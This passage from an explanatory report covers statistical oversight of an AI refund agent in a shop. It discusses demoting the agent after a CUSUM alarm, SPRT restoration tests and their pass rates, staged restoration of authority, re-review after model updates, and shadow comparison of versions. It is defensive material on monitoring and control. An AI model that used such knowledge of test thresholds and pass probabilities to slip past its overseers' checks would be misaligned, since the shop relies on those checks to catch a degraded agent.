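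Demoting the agent only in the product category that raised the alarm is risky because the fault may also affect other categories, which share a model, a payment tool and often a policy file. After an alarm, the shop can audit most refunds in the other categories for a few days. If their error rate is still near 2%, partial demotion is enough.

### Evidence for restoration

The simplest restoration rule is to demote the agent when the chart is above its threshold and restore it when the chart falls below. Under this rule, the agent switches repeatedly between demotion and restoration, because the chart is barely under the threshold just after the shop restores the agent. At that point, even a sound agent has a 41% chance of another demotion within its next 26 refunds.

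A separate restoration test avoids this by starting at zero and counting only refunds that the agent handles after the demotion, or after the repair if there was one. It leaves out the errors that caused the alarm because the chart picked them out as a run of bad results, which a sound agent would be unlikely to repeat. As before, the shop judges the agent's own proposals, not the corrected payments.

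If half of all demotions follow real faults and nobody repairs anything, an agent that passes the SPRT still has about a 5% chance of being degraded. Repeating the test weakens it, because a degraded agent passes 5% of the time and, with unlimited attempts, will eventually pass, after about 2,000 reviewed refunds on average. Allowing one retest without a repair is a reasonable compromise. A sound agent fails both tests only 1 time in 400, and a degraded agent passes at least one of them about 10% of the time. After two failures, someone should have to find and change something before the agent is tested again.

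The test also often passes an agent that is only partly repaired. An agent whose error rate has fallen from 6% to 3% passes about three times in four. A shop that would not accept 3% needs a test with p1 set at 3%, which takes many more refunds to complete.

Fast restoration also had a drawback in the simulation by Shihab and colleagues. After conditions began to improve, the quick-cut rule first raised an agent's level after 10.7 intervals on average, compared with 17.1 for the symmetric rule. But 56% of its increases came while trust was still below 0.60, the threshold the researchers chose for the comparison, compared with 48% for the symmetric rule.

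The shop can restore the agent's authority in stages. The tianpan.co post suggests letting an agent handle refunds under $50 first, then $100, then $200, with a record at each stage. The CUSUM can also have a head start after a restoration, meaning it starts above zero and so signals sooner if the error rate is still high.

### After a change of version

After a model is replaced by a new version, the old record is, in Shajari's terms, still valid evidence but no longer applicable. Under Zhang and Zhang's rules, a user who grants an agent authority also lists, at that time, the kinds of change that leave that authority in force. Any other change suspends it, even if the agent's actions stay within the ceiling.

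Suppose the shop puts the agent back under review after every new version and runs the restoration test. A sound agent then makes about 5% of its refunds under review if the supplier updates the model monthly, and 20% if the updates are weekly. With daily updates, the agent usually wouldn't finish the test before the next update, so in practice it could not work autonomously. Zhang and Zhang similarly criticize systems that cancel permission after any change to an agent's files, because these systems detect every change but reject many harmless ones. The shop would do better to save the full test for a new model, a new payment tool or a rewritten policy, and to audit more refunds for a few days after smaller changes.

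When the shop sets a fresh baseline for a new version, it collects new evidence but still compares the version with the 2% error rate it accepted before. Weber and Taneja separate three reasons for a change in scores: the agent got worse, people changed how they want the work done, or the scoring changed. Each calls for a different response, and only the first is a reason to roll back the agent.

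The shop can avoid most of the extra reviewing by running the new version at the shadow level before switching. Both versions decide the same refunds, but only the old one pays them. When their decisions match, both are right or both are wrong, so staff need to check only the refunds where the versions differ. If the versions disagree on 5% of refunds, a comparison over 1,000 refunds takes 50 reviews. This works only if the supplier lets the shop keep the old version running until the comparison is finished.
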